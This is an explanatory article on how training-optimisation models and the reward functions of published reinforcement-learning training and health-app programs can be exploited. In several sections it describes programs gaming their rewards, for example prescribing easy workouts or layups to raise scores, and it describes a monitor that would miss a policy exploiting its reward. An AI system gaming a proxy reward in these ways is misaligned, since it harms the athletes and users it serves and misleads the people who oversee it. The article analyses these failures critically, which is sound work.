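It isn't obvious that the best plan should have no rest days before the final break. A hard session on Monday leaves the athlete tired on Tuesday and so lowers Tuesday's limit. An easier Monday might allow enough extra training later in the week to make up for the training lost on Monday.

The proof excludes this possibility with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for the best solution to a problem with constraints. The test assigns each limit a multiplier, the amount race-day performance would rise if the athlete could exceed that limit by one unit. In a linear problem like this one, a plan that stays within every limit is optimal if it has a consistent set of multipliers, none of which is negative and which are above zero only for limits the plan reaches.

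Ceddia and colleagues work backwards from the race to calculate how much loosening each day's training limit slightly would change race-day performance. In the last days, any training does harm, so the only limit that matters is that training can't go below zero. On earlier days, a session affects race-day performance directly and also changes the limits on all the training days that follow. The calculation adds the direct effect to the changes in later limits, each multiplied by that limit's effect on performance. A session may reduce the next day's limit, but the total is always positive because fatigue fades faster than fitness, so cutting back on any of those earlier days would lower race-day performance.

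This result depends on the shape of Banister's two curves, since other linear models can have more varied optimal plans. In an appendix, Ceddia and colleagues use an invented response in which the effect of a session rises for eight days and then fades to zero over the next four. With this response, the best plan alternates blocks of hard training with rest.

### One enormous session

Scarf and colleagues found a related problem while studying power and heart-rate data from ten competitive male cyclists. In the Banister model, the effects of separate sessions add up, so two sessions of fixed size each help most when done the same number of days before a race. The best plan under the model is therefore to do both at once. With the values in the table above and no daily limit, the best plan for an athlete with a fixed total load for the month is to do all of it eight days before the race.

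The equation allows this because the last hour of a session counts as much as the first. Scarf and colleagues attribute the flaw to representing each session with one number, which doesn't account for how the work already done makes the rest of the session more tiring.

In 2003, the physiologist Thierry Busso published a model in which fatigue depends on recent training. It replaces the constant k₂ with a quantity that changes from day to day:

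k₂(i) = k₃ × Σ w(j)e^(−(i−j)/τ₃)

The sum covers the days j before day i. A session that follows several hard days now causes more fatigue per unit of load than the same session after a quiet week, which matches experience. But after a long enough rest, k₂ falls almost to zero. The next session then causes almost no fatigue however large it is, so the constraint on fatigue no longer limits its size.

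Ceddia and colleagues call this an optimisation loophole. They closed it with an arbitrary cap on the load of each session, trying 1,000 and then 5,000 units for an athlete whose baseline performance is 100. With Busso's fitted values, the model predicts that a fully rested athlete who does a 5,000-unit session will perform at 250 the next day. Similarly, it predicts that a well-rested person who ran a marathon would perform better the day after. After such a session, the fatigue per unit of load jumps and takes about four days to fall below the fitness per unit. The best plans therefore alternate the largest permitted session with days off, in a pattern that depends on the cap.

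Busso's model fits data better than Banister's, but that does not make it safe to optimise. Scarf and colleagues note that it still favours doing all the sessions at the same time.

### Repairs with diminishing returns

Ceddia and colleagues then changed the Banister model until its best plans resembled those of elite athletes, who usually alternate harder and easier periods (*periodisation*) and taper before a competition.

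| Change to the model | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Each extra unit of load in a session adds less fitness than the one before | Steady training followed by a gradual taper |
| Fatigue from earlier days reduces the fitness gained from a session | Hard days separated by rest |
| Larger sessions have longer-lasting effects | Periods of harder and easier training, then a taper |

The shape of the taper depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the fitness gained from each additional unit shrinks exponentially as the session goes on, at a rate set by a constant k₃ (unrelated to Busso's). The athlete should stop when the next unit would add as much fatigue on race day as fitness. With j days to go, this happens at a load of

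w = k₃ × [ln(k₁/k₂) + j × (1/τ₂ − 1/τ₁)]

The best daily load falls linearly as the race approaches. With k₃ at 200 units and time constants of 10 and 2 days, each session in the taper is 80 units smaller than the previous day's. If returns diminish as a power law, the best taper is exponential, with large reductions at first and smaller ones later.

The second change in the table produces rest days because training while tired brings less benefit. The rests get longer as this effect gets stronger. If the effect is strong and returns within each session also diminish quickly, the best plan includes hardly any training and leaves performance about where it started.

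When the model includes diminishing returns and longer-lasting effects for large sessions, the optimised 90-day plan resembles a familiar training plan, with several phases of alternating load, a steadier period and a gradual taper. Ceddia and colleagues warn against reading too much into these phases, because the search can stop at a plan that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

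The new parameters were chosen for demonstration and were not fitted to athletes. Some of the resulting plans still begin with an unrealistically large session or cause a large drop in performance through fatigue. None of the models includes injury.

A deeper limitation of the repairs is that Ceddia and colleagues judged them by how closely the plans matched existing practice. They acknowledge that a mismatch could mean either that the model lacks something or that coaches train athletes badly. A prediction of 416 million units is clearly a fault in the model. A smaller disagreement, such as whether a taper should last ten days or fourteen, would be harder to interpret, because there is good evidence that tapering and periodisation work but too little to show which version is best.

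### A good fit to past training

The Banister model often fits training records well. Ceddia and colleagues cite a study of nine swimmers in which the model accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the variation in a swimmer's performance (r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.97).

The r² of 0.79 comes from the swimmers' actual training, which included nothing like the optimised plan. In the exercise-bike example, by the same equation, a steady load of about 22 units a day would produce the 33-unit gain in fourteen weeks. The plan's first session is 896 units, about 40 times as much. A straight line may describe the response to ordinary loads accurately and still be badly wrong at 40 times those loads, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

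A high r² doesn't even establish that the model can predict performance under ordinary training. *The effects of measurement* (Stephens Hemingway, Burgess and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of weightlifters, a hammer thrower and Australian Rules footballers that reported mostly moderate to strong fits. None had held back data to test the model's predictions.

In *Statistical flaws of the fitness-fatigue sports performance prediction model*, Marchal, Benazieb and colleagues (2025) found that adding the fatigue parameters did not significantly improve prediction. They confirmed this on two independent datasets. The break-even time depends on those parameters. Without the fatigue term, the best plan under the model would be to train to the limit right up to the day before the race. A program that optimises the full model therefore schedules rest using the model's least well supported part.

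Researchers have nevertheless treated a close fit as a reason to plan training with a model. *A new approach to predict changes in physical condition* (Matabuena and Rodríguez-López, 2016) fitted an extended Banister model with six constants to one cyclist's data and obtained an R² of 0.99. It reported no test on data held back from the fitting, but concluded that the improved accuracy led to "an important tool for planning sports coaching".

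The same problem affects any program that learns by training simulated athletes. If the simulator uses the Banister equation, a program that searches thoroughly enough will find that maximal daily training earns the highest reward. Further tests in the same simulator will confirm the result because they share its errors. Designers can look for such errors before trusting a simulator by optimising it as hard as they can and checking whether the best plan is absurd.

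A simulator could pass that check and still be wrong. Nobody would follow a plan with a predicted 58-fold improvement in four weeks, but a repaired model could produce a plausible plan that is 15 per cent too hard for a particular runner. Both the program and her coach might fail to detect the error until she slowed down.

### Comparing plans and setting targets

Scarf and colleagues consider the models unsuitable for optimising a training schedule but useful for describing how large fitness and fatigue effects are and how long they last. They also think the models can help coaches compare given training programmes and design a taper. Earlier researchers compared the Banister model's predictions for a few realistic tapers, which is much safer than searching every possible sequence of loads.

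The comparison still requires reliable parameters for the individual athlete. In the cyclists' data, the fitness time constants estimated from one performance measure ranged from 16 to 169 days. Scarf and colleagues conclude that coaches should not plan with general estimates. *The fitness-fatigue model* (2022) adds that the estimates change with the starting values, the fitting method and the measure of load. It advises coaches to use the model as a guide but make the decisions themselves.

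Researchers are still extending the model. For example, *Advancing training effectiveness prediction in mass sport through longitudinal data* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added nonlinear and time-varying effects using data from 13 people who cycled for twelve weeks.

Montmain, Couturier and Dray (2026) propose a more ambitious defence in *New perspectives for the fitness fatigue model*. They argue that sports scientists should use control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer machines, to calculate training from the athlete's estimated fitness and fatigue. One of their methods steers performance towards a target while penalising load and fatigue. This removes the incentive for endless training, because exceeding the target brings no extra reward. In their example, a heavy penalty on fatigue slows progress so much that the simulated athlete has not reached the target after 70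 days.

Montmain and colleagues do not defend the model's accuracy, and they say physiologists would need to validate their approach before anyone used it. One of their simulations shows why. From day 100, something outside the model lowers the athlete's performance. The controller responds by increasing the training load, which brings performance back to the target because the simulated body still follows the equation. In a real athlete, the drop could be a sign of illness or overreaching, and more training could make it worse. The paper separately describes a way to detect mismatches between predicted and measured performance. A controller for real athletes would need to run that check before adding load.

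## The reward functions of published training systems

Several research teams have published the reward functions of programs that choose training sessions. Two of these programs have made recommendations to coaches of real athletes. The rest have planned training for simulated athletes or learned from the records of a professional speed-skating team. Readers can use the published formulas to work out which plans would score well and whether the reported results would differ if the reward were wrong.

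### A five-part reward for sprinters

*Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning* (Hu, Liu and Pei, 2026) gives the most detailed example. Its program learned offline, from existing records. Every morning it receives 19 numbers that describe a sprinter's condition and ranks 62 possible sessions. Each session combines a type of training, such as acceleration work or rest, with an intensity and a volume. The program shows the three highest-ranked sessions to the coach, who decides.

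The reward for each day is:

R = 5 × performance + 3 × adaptation − 2 × risk − 10 × fatigue event − 0.5 × excess fatigue

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Performance | Day-on-day relative improvement in 30 m sprint time and jump height, against the sprinter's own baseline |
| Adaptation | Improvement over the week in a composite fatigue index |
| Risk | 1 if the acute:chronic workload ratio (ACWR) is above 1.5 or HRV has been falling for at least three days, otherwise 0 |
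| Fatigue event | 1 if at least three of five warning signs last for three consecutive days, otherwise 0 |
| Excess fatigue | The amount by which estimated fatigue exceeds 0.8 |

The five warning signs are a high score on a fatigue questionnaire, an ACWR above 1.4, HRV below 70 per cent of baseline, estimated fatigue above 0.82, and a high blood level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. Hu and colleagues call the combination a "fatigue/load event" and say it is not a diagnosis of overtraining syndrome.

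Three strength and conditioning coaches set the initial weights through a Delphi procedure, giving their opinions over several rounds until they converged. The researchers then adjusted the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward that best explains people's choices. This ties the reward to what coaches do, including their mistakes, so a risk that the coaches underrated will also be underweighted in the reward.

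### What one warning costs

The weights mean little without the units of the terms they multiply. Hu and colleagues describe performance change as a relative improvement, which suggests a fraction. If so, a 1 per cent gain enters as 0.01 and, with a weight of 5, adds 0.05 points. A day that the program flags as risky subtracts 2 points, enough to offset a 40 per cent gain in performance. A fatigue event offsets a 200 per cent gain.

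The sprinters who used the program improved by about 4 per cent in 18 weeks, averaged over the 30 m sprint and the jump. If counted once, that gain is worth about 0.2 points, a tenth of the penalty for one flagged day. If the program instead earns the points every day that a sprinter stays 4 per cent above baseline, ten such days offset one flag. Either way, the reward depends mostly on avoiding warnings, and the program's best policy would be to keep the workload ratio steady even if the sprinters gained little speed.

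But the performance term may be on a larger scale. The program's state variables are in standard deviations, and if the reward uses the same units, the penalty for a flagged day cancels a gain of 0.4 standard deviations. The paper's estimates of average reward, between 0.27 and 0.42 per step, would also be hard to reach with fractions as small as 0.04. A coach would need to know the units as well as the weights to tell how this program trades speed against caution.

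The risk term has only two values. A workload ratio of 1.49 incurs no penalty, while ratios of 1.51 and 3.0 both incur a 2-point penalty, so the term does not discourage further overload once a day counts as risky. The fatigue event has a similar gap. It requires three consecutive days of warning signs, so a program could allow two, schedule a rest and start again. Hu and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and the protection against it comes from a separate safety gate they added, which screens sessions for high workload ratios and runs of very hard days.

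Several measurements count more than once, including the workload ratio and HRV, which each contribute to both the risk term and the fatigue event. The workload ratio's link with injury is weak and disputed. Only a fall in HRV counts against the program, although HRV can also rise in overreached runners. Some measure of fatigue appears in three of the five terms, but none of the terms includes injury or 100 m time.

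The paper also does not explain where its daily performance values came from. It lists the 30 m sprint and the jump among its daily measurements, but formal tests of both took place on only seven of the 140 days. If the researchers carried the last test result forward, the performance term would be zero for weeks and then change sharply on the day of a test, and the immediate reward would go to whichever session the sprinter did that day.

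### The results of the two sprint squads

The study compared 35 sprinters in a squad that used the program with 35 in a squad at the same centre that followed conventional block periodisation, in which each block of weeks has its own emphasis. The performance figures are changes from the start of the study to the end of the competition phase, 18 weeks later.

| Outcome | Squad with the program | Comparison squad | In the reward? |
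|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m time | 0.229 s faster | 0.011 s slower | No |
| 30 m time | 0.143 s faster | 0.039 s faster | Yes |
| Jump height | 2.15 cm higher | 0.02 cm lower | Yes |
| Fatigue/load events | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| Injuries | 5 | 4 | No |

The difference of 0.240 seconds over 100 m (95 per cent confidence interval 0.128 to 0.352) is very large for sprinters at this level. It is also the most informative performance result, because the program was not directly rewarded for 100 m times. Part of the difference reflects a poor season for the comparison squad. Hu and colleagues give the usual gain from twelve weeks of conventional training as 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. If the comparison squad had improved by that much, the difference would have been 0.08 to 0.18 seconds.

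The result of zero fatigue events against seven cannot show that the reward is a good one. The program lost 10 points for every event, so any program that optimised this reward competently, with a coach who followed its advice, should have had fewer events, even if they had nothing to do with health. If the designers had instead subtracted 10 points whenever a sprinter trained in red shoes, fewer sessions in red shoes would show that the program had learned its reward, but not that the sprinters were healthier.

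The workload ratio makes the problem worse because it is calculated from the training itself. If a coach keeps the ratio below 1.4, one of the five warning signs cannot occur, and an event then requires three of the remaining four. The squad with the program did spend fewer days outside the range from 0.8 to 1.3. Its sprinters may also have been less exhausted, since the other signs include a blood test and a questionnaire, but a count of events cannot distinguish less exhaustion from the effect of controlling the ratio.

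Injuries are a better test because they are not in the reward. The squad with the program had five injuries and the other squad had four, over 4,900 athlete-days each. This is no evidence that avoiding fatigue events prevented injuries, but with only nine injuries in total, the study could have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

The same circularity affects two other results. Hu and colleagues calculated each sprinter's daily reward and found it was higher in the squad that used the program. They acknowledge that this "does not independently validate the policy's effectiveness". They also used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from old records how much reward a new policy would have earned. Three methods gave 0.42, 0.39 and 0.41 per step, compared with 0.27 for the coaches' existing decisions. They calculated no uncertainty intervals, and even a precise estimate would show only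 that the policy earns more of this reward.

Something other than the program could explain the faster times. The study did not assign sprinters to the program at random, and each method had only one squad, so the effect of any other difference between the squads would look like an effect of the program. The confidence interval accounts for variation among sprinters but not for these differences between squads. The coach could accept a recommendation, change its intensity or volume by one level, or reject it. The paper lists the acceptance rate as an outcome, but its results section does not report it, so readers cannot tell how closely the sprinters' training followed the policy.

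Hu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits themselves and describe their findings as associations. They also note that they did not compare the program with a simpler rule, such as one based on HRV alone. The comparison squad's coaches did not routinely use daily measurements, so the benefit, if real, could have come simply from looking at the data. The review took an estimated two to three hours per athlete each week, which gave each sprinter a lot of extra attention.

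### Four terms and 338 athletes

The trial by Xia and colleagues had a stronger design. It randomly assigned 338 athletes from track, swimming, basketball, soccer and tennis to training that a program recommended or to conventional coaching for 16 weeks. Coaches made the final decisions and adopted 87 per cent of the recommendations. The reward has four terms:

R = 0.4 × performance gain + 0.3 × (1 / injury risk) + 0.2 × adherence rate + 0.1 × recovery quality

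The researchers chose the weights by grid search, testing 100 combinations in simulated 16-week training periods and keeping the one with the highest composite score for performance, injuries and adherence. The winning weights scored 8.7 out of 10, and two similar sets scored 8.5 and 8.4. The composite score already depends on a judgement about how much injury risk a gain in performance is worth, so the search could not settle that question empirically. The search also excluded weights above 0.4 for injury risk and below 0.3 for performance.

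If injury risk is a probability, dividing by it means that the same reduction of one percentage point raises the reward by very different amounts depending on the starting risk.

| Fall in injury risk | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| From 40 to 39 per cent | 0.02 |
| From 10 to 9 per cent | 0.33 |
| From 2 to 1 per cent | 15 |

The program would receive almost no reward for reducing the risk to an athlete in serious danger, but a large reward for making a safe athlete slightly safer. The term grows without limit as the risk approaches zero, so if rest brings the estimated risk close enough to zero, resting receives the highest reward. The description of the reward gives no scale for injury risk, and the designers may have rescaled it to prevent such extremes. Even then, each percentage-point reduction would bring more reward as the risk falls. Subtracting the risk instead would have rewarded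 each percentage-point reduction equally.

The adherence term rewards the program when athletes do what it prescribes. A plan that nobody follows is useless, but a program can raise adherence simply by prescribing sessions that athletes find easy or enjoyable. The term can also work against health, because the program earns less reward when a runner stops a session early to protect a sore Achilles tendon than when the runner completes it.

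Xia and colleagues also trained a version of the program on performance gain alone. Performance improved by 10.1 per cent with this version, compared with 12.3 per cent with the full reward. If the figures are right, the terms for injury, adherence and recovery improved performance, perhaps because athletes who stay healthy miss less training. Without injury figures for both versions, the comparison does not show whether rewarding performance alone would have led to more injuries than the full reward.

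The 12.3 per cent gain comes from a formula that multiplies each athlete's percentage change in performance by a weight for the sport, so it is not a plain change in speed or strength. For track sprinters, the reported gain is 11.2 per cent. If a man who runs 400 m in 47 seconds cut his time by that much, he would finish in under 42 seconds, well below the world record. The results also cover cycling, rowing and weightlifting, although the table of participants lists no athletes from those sports.

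### The reported fall in injuries

The main injury result is a 43 per cent reduction. The measurement is better than in the sprint study because Xia and colleagues identified injuries from medical records using published criteria, and the assessors agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The reward contains an estimate of injury risk, but the result counts injuries that doctors recorded, so a program that had only learned to lower its own estimate would not necessarily have reduced that count.

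The 43 per cent probably comes from the two-year follow-up, although the paper does not connect the figures. Over those two years, 12.3 per cent of athletes in the program's group were injured, against 21.7 per cent of the others, a relative reduction of 43 per cent. The hazard ratio was 0.61, which means that the injury rate at any given time was about 39 per cent lower in the program's group.

Another injury figure is hard to reconcile with these. A note to the results gives injury rates per 100 training hours, averaging 4.4 for athletes who used the program. At that rate, someone who trained 15 hours a week would have about ten injuries during the 16-week trial, which cannot be true of a group in which only one athlete in eight had any injury over two years. The column heading gives the same numbers as percentages, so the note may be wrong, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the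 43 per cent with some caution.

Even if the injury figure were accurate, the cause would be unclear because athletes and coaches knew which group they were in. Xia and colleagues suggest that people may have tried harder because they were being observed, that athletes may have performed better because they believed in the technology, and that coaches who reviewed more data may have managed training better without the program's help. They propose a trial with a sham program that gives random recommendations, which would separate the value of the policy from the value of having a program at all.

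In one of their own tests, 84 athletes stopped using the program for two weeks after a year on it, and their performance fell by an average of 8.2 per cent. The program's group was only 9.6 per cent ahead of the control group at that point. Fitness built over a year should not mostly disappear in two weeks, even with less suitable training. The performance tests may have been sensitive to freshness or motivation, in which case the largest term in the reward partly measured something other than lasting improvement.

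### Rewards for simulated athletes

Researchers can try riskier rewards in simulation because no one can be injured. In *A Proximal Policy Optimization-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Real-Time Personalized Endurance Training*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a program on records of 40 synthetic runners. Their reward combines performance gain, fatigue, injury risk and compliance with recovery advice. They report an 18.6 per cent improvement in performance and 22.4 per cent less injury risk.

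The printed formula has its symbols in a surprising order. Taken literally, it adds 0.40 times the fatigue index and subtracts 0.25 times recovery compliance, so a program would do well by exhausting a runner who ignored her rest days. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper elsewhere calls fatigue a penalty and lists performance gain first among the weighted terms. The likely intention was:

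R = 0.40 × performance gain − 0.20 × fatigue − 0.25 × injury risk + 0.15 × recovery compliance

An engineer who copied the published version would build the wrong program, and nothing during training would reveal the error because the program's reward would keep rising.

Wu and colleagues also removed reward terms one at a time and retrained the program with ten random seeds for each version. Removing the fatigue penalty raised short-term reward, but it also raised their measure of injury risk by 28 per cent. Removing the injury penalty raised that measure by 31 per cent. Removing the recovery compliance term reduced the share of sessions that runners completed by 9 per cent. Some of the increase in reward is automatic, since a formula with fewer penalties gives higher scores. The increase in risk is more informative, though it depends on how the researchers programmed the simulated runners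 to respond.

A basketball system by Wu (2025), in *DDPG-LSTM Framework for Personalized Athlete Training Plan Optimization and Competition Strategy Generation*, has a clearer flaw in its reward. The text explains that training load should be neither too high nor too low, but the formula is:

load reward = (ideal load − current load) / (maximum load − minimum load)

If the ideal load is 500 and the range runs from 0 to 1,000, a player earns 0.5 for not training, 0 for training at the ideal load, and −0.5 for training at 1,000. This term is highest when the player does not train. A penalty for distance from the ideal in either direction would have matched the explanation.

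The reward also includes shooting accuracy, measured as hits divided by shots. A program that controls the content of training could raise accuracy by prescribing layups, without making anyone a better shooter. Players would then get less practice at the shots they find hard.

Wu judges the training plans mainly by *training stress balance*, which compares long-term with recent training load. A positive balance means that an athlete has been training less than usual, and coaches often read it as a sign of freshness. The program kept the balance positive, and Wu takes this to mean that players avoided both overtraining and undertraining. But a player who stops training for two weeks also has a positive balance. In the reported results, the balance is positive while long-term load rises and recent load stays flat. With the usual formulas, long-term load rises only while current training exceeds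 it, which should make the balance negative.

The data consist of 500 records, one for each player, with measurements such as heart rate, speed and jump height. A single record cannot show how a player responded to a hard week of training, so the responses the program learned from must have come from the simulation.

### A gym program that rewards finishing

The gym recommender by Rosema, Torkamaan and Mansoury (2026), in *Personalized Recommender Systems for Gym Workouts*, plans one session of eight exercises for a synthetic user. In its fullest version it chooses the exercise, sets, repetitions and load, which gives 432,915 possible combinations at each step. The session receives a score between −1 and 1 for qualities such as variety, fatigue management and how well the prescription suits the user. Simulated users may skip exercises, especially when the accumulated work is high for their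 capacity. The final reward is:

final reward = session score × exercises completed / 8

Suppose a demanding session scores 0.9 but the user skips two of its eight exercises. The reward is 0.9 × 6/8, or about 0.68. An easier session that scores 0.75 earns the full 0.75 if the user finishes it, so the program will select the easier one. This may be right for a beginner who would otherwise give up, but someone who wants to get stronger could spend years doing workouts that are too easy. Rosema and colleagues note that optimising completion can come at the expense of fatigue management or prescription quality.

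When the session score is negative, the multiplication gives the program a higher reward if the user skips exercises. A session that scores −0.4 earns −0.4 if the user completes it and −0.2 if she skips half. This is reasonable for a bad session, but it gives a program that cannot find a good one an incentive to prescribe exercises that users will skip.

When the program only had to choose exercises, a simple rule written by the researchers earned a higher reward (0.932) than the policy learned through reinforcement learning (0.859). When the task also included sets, repetitions, load and skipping, the learned policy earned 0.821 and the rule 0.483. The researchers attribute the rule's success on the easier task partly to its design, which already included several qualities that the reward measured. These figures are all rewards, so they rank the methods but do not show which workouts are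 better for people. Rosema and colleagues say that their simulator is suitable for comparing methods but not for claims of clinical validity.

### Copying a speed-skating coach

Using historical records avoids the need for a simulator, but the records are often missing reward values. *Optimizing Elite Sports Training* (Bilalis, 2025), a master's thesis, used five years of training records from a Dutch professional speed-skating team. For each of 3,290 sessions, the program had to choose among skating, cycling, walking, strength and conditioning, or rest. The reward came from fitness tests that included heart-rate measurements.

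Most sessions had no test, so Bilalis filled in the missing rewards, some from neighbouring dates and some with zero. The average reward was 11.7, the standard deviation 40.2 and the maximum 168. Those figures are consistent with about 8 per cent of sessions having a reward near 150 and the rest zero. A program trained on such data could learn to rate whatever the skaters did around test days as excellent training. If the coach scheduled easy days before tests, those days would look highly effective, while the months of work that produced the fitness would get no immediate reward.

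Bilalis had no skaters to test the policies on, so he measured how often each policy chose the same type of session as the coach. A policy that always chose skating would have matched the coach's choice 33 per cent of the time.

| Method | Agreement with the coach |
|---|---|
| Best method adapted from online reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 79% |
| Random forest, which learns to predict the coach's choice | 85% |

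The random forest scored highest because it was trained to imitate the coach, and the test measured agreement with the coach. As Bilalis points out, a policy that agrees with the coach 40 per cent of the time could be better than one that agrees every time. A low score might mean that the program has found better training or that it would harm the skaters, and the records are not enough to tell which. Unlike the evaluation in the sprint study, this one does not use the reward, but it still relies on a proxy for good training, the coach's decisions.

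### How far ahead each program looks

The discount factor is as much a part of the reward's design as the weights, although the papers cover it in much less detail. The table shows how much a future reward counts if each step is one day, as in the sprint program.

| Discount factor | Where it appears | Time for a reward to lose half its weight | Weight after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Xia and colleagues, elite athletes | 5 days | 0.3% |
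| 0.95 | Hu and colleagues | 14 days | 12% |
| 0.98 | Xia and colleagues, novices | 34 days | 43% |
| 0.99 | Wu and colleagues; Wu | 69 days | 66% |

For the sprint program, the weight after 42 days is 0.95 to the 42nd power, or about 0.12. The penalty for a fatigue event is 10 points, but an event six weeks away counts as only 1.2 points in today's decision. A warning tomorrow counts as 1.9 points. The program would therefore choose a fatigue event in six weeks over a single day's warning tomorrow. The two penalties are equal when the fatigue event is about 32 days away.

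If the performance term measures daily change, discounting also gives credit for gains that do not last, because a later loss counts for less than the earlier gain. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, a program keeps 88 per cent of the credit for a 4 per cent improvement that the sprinter loses completely six weeks later. The reward therefore favours early peaks, although sprinters usually want to be fastest at a championship late in the season.

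Xia and colleagues found the best settings for each type of athlete, and the discount factor was lowest for elite athletes, which they associate with an emphasis on immediate performance. Concern for health would suggest a higher factor for elite athletes than for novices, because elite athletes train closest to their limits and overtraining syndrome can take months to develop. With a factor of 0.87, an injury six weeks away has almost no influence on today's session, whatever weight the designers gave to injury.

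There are good reasons to discount future rewards. Short, noisy records make it hard to link a result to a session two months earlier, and a program that tries may learn from coincidences. A lower discount factor can also make learning more stable. But designers who choose it for that reason are also deciding how much weight the program gives to the athlete's condition next season.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. The gym program's factor of 0.99 gives later steps nearly full weight, but each step is one exercise and the task ends after the eighth. If a heavy session leaves the user too sore to train for a week, the reward for that session stays the same. Nothing that happens after day 140 affects the sprint program's reward either.

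### Looking for reward hacking

None of these papers tested for reward hacking. A direct test would optimise the reward harder and check whether an outcome outside it, such as injury, got worse. The sprint study recorded injuries, but for only one version of the policy and after the coach had changed or rejected an unknown share of its recommendations. The trial by Xia and colleagues came closer because it included a performance-only version, whose incomplete reward a program might exploit. However, the published comparison covers only performance.

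The experiments by Wu and colleagues come closest to a real test. They show that a program with an incomplete reward can score higher while its simulated runners face more risk. They do not show whether the full reward also has gaps, because the researchers measured success largely by the quantities in that reward. A harm missing from both the reward and the simulator would not appear in the results for any version of the program.

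The sprint program's training method penalises sessions that coaches rarely chose in similar circumstances, which should keep the program away from the most extreme plans. However, the penalty applies to the choice of session, not to the condition the sprinter ends up in. A similar penalty was ineffective for this reason in the glucose simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues also ran a weekly monitor that would restore an earlier version of the policy if its estimated value fell by more than 5 per cent. The estimate dipped by 2 to 3 per cent in weeks 11, 14 and 17, so the policy stayed in place. The monitor is a useful guard against a policy that gets worse at earning its reward, but it would not have detected one that had begun to exploit the reward, because the estimate would have risen.

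## Rewards in health apps and automated treatment

Health apps allow a more direct test of a reward than most training programs do. An app can decide at random, hundreds of times for the same person, whether to send a prompt, and record what happens next. Researchers can then follow users for months to see whether the rewarded quantity and the intended outcome rose together.

| System | What the reward measures | Intended outcome |
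|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | Steps in the 30 minutes after a possible prompt | Lasting activity and lower blood pressure |
| PEARL | Steps in the 24 hours after a prompt | Lasting activity |
| Oralytics | Seconds of good brushing, minus a cost for too many messages | Healthy teeth and gums |
| Sepsis programs | Survival, sometimes with organ-failure scores and lactate | Survival in good health |
| Medical chatbots | Points on a grading rubric | Advice that helps patients |

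### HeartSteps and the half-hour after a prompt

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for people with stage 1 hypertension, or mildly raised blood pressure. A learning algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion at each of five daily times the user has chosen. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes.

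The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, lists steps over 30 minutes, steps over the day, and moderate to vigorous activity as outcomes. Blood pressure is neither a registered outcome nor part of the reward.

The designers use a logarithm because step counts are very uneven. Most half-hours contain few steps and a few contain thousands, so without it a handful of long walks would dominate what the algorithm learns. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) adds 0.5 to each count before taking the logarithm, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the algorithm's reward does the same, it is:

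reward = ln(steps + 0.5)

Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 then adds 0.69 to the reward, and going from 0 to 100 adds 5.3. This suits an app for inactive people, because getting someone to start walking matters more than lengthening a walk. But going from 0 steps to 1 adds 1.1, which is more than the reward for going from 1,000 to 2,000. Liao and colleagues note that wristbands sometimes count hand movements as steps, so a little of the reward may come from movements such as picking up a phone.

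The short windows also miss most of the day, since five half-hours cover only two and a half hours. If a user who normally walks at seven in the evening gets a prompt at noon and walks then instead, the noon reward rises but the day's total stays the same. The algorithm doesn't record the missing evening walk unless it falls in another window. The reward also favours prompts that produce steps over those that help in other ways. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) reports that in the first HeartSteps trial, suggestions to walk raised the step count more than suggestions to move briefly after sitting. One would expect a step count to show this difference regardless of which kind of suggestion is better for the heart.

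The designers worried most that users would tire of the prompts. In the first trial, 37 inactive adults received prompts at random for 42 days, and the effect on steps shrank as the study went on. An algorithm that maximised only steps in the next half-hour would keep sending prompts that still worked a little, even as they made the user less willing to respond to later ones.

### How HeartSteps charges for a prompt

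Liao and colleagues dealt with fatigue by adding a *dosage* variable, X, which tracks how many suggestions the user has had lately:

next X = 0.95 × X + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision, or + 0 if it hasn't

A suggestion's weight in the dosage halves after about 13 decision times, or nearly three days. If the app sends something before every decision time, the dosage climbs towards 20.

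Each night the algorithm estimates how much future reward a prompt would cost at each level of dosage. It does this with a simplified model in which today's prompt affects the future only by raising the dosage. The estimated cost is:

cost of a prompt = γ × (future reward after no prompt − future reward after a prompt)

The algorithm then calculates the probability that a prompt's immediate gain exceeds this penalty, and sends the prompt with roughly that probability. It keeps the chance of sending between 10 and 80 per cent so that it continues to learn and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

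The researchers chose the discount factor γ by simulation, and 0.9 performed best in all three rounds of their test. With five decisions a day, a reward one week away then counts for 2.5 per cent as much as an immediate one. The cost term can discourage a burst of prompts that annoys a user within a few days, but it barely accounts for a user deleting the app in the third month.

In the simulations, the algorithm earned more total reward for 29 of 37 users than a standard algorithm that ignored delayed effects. The average gain was about 30 points over 450 decisions, equivalent to roughly 7 per cent more steps in each window. The simulation modelled users' fatigue with prompts using the same dosage variable as the algorithm, which gave the algorithm an advantage. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* that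 simple linear simulators of this kind cannot reproduce the irregular patterns of real walking.

In early data from eight real users, seven walked more than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. The average gain was 125 steps per half-hour, but there was no control group, so enthusiasm for a new gadget could explain part of it. The cost term did not limit prompts well enough for two users. One responded strongly at first and began to lose interest around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start to cut back on prompts until about 16 July. Another showed no benefit, yet still had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of a prompt at each decision. Liao and colleagues judged this chance too high and began revising the algorithm.

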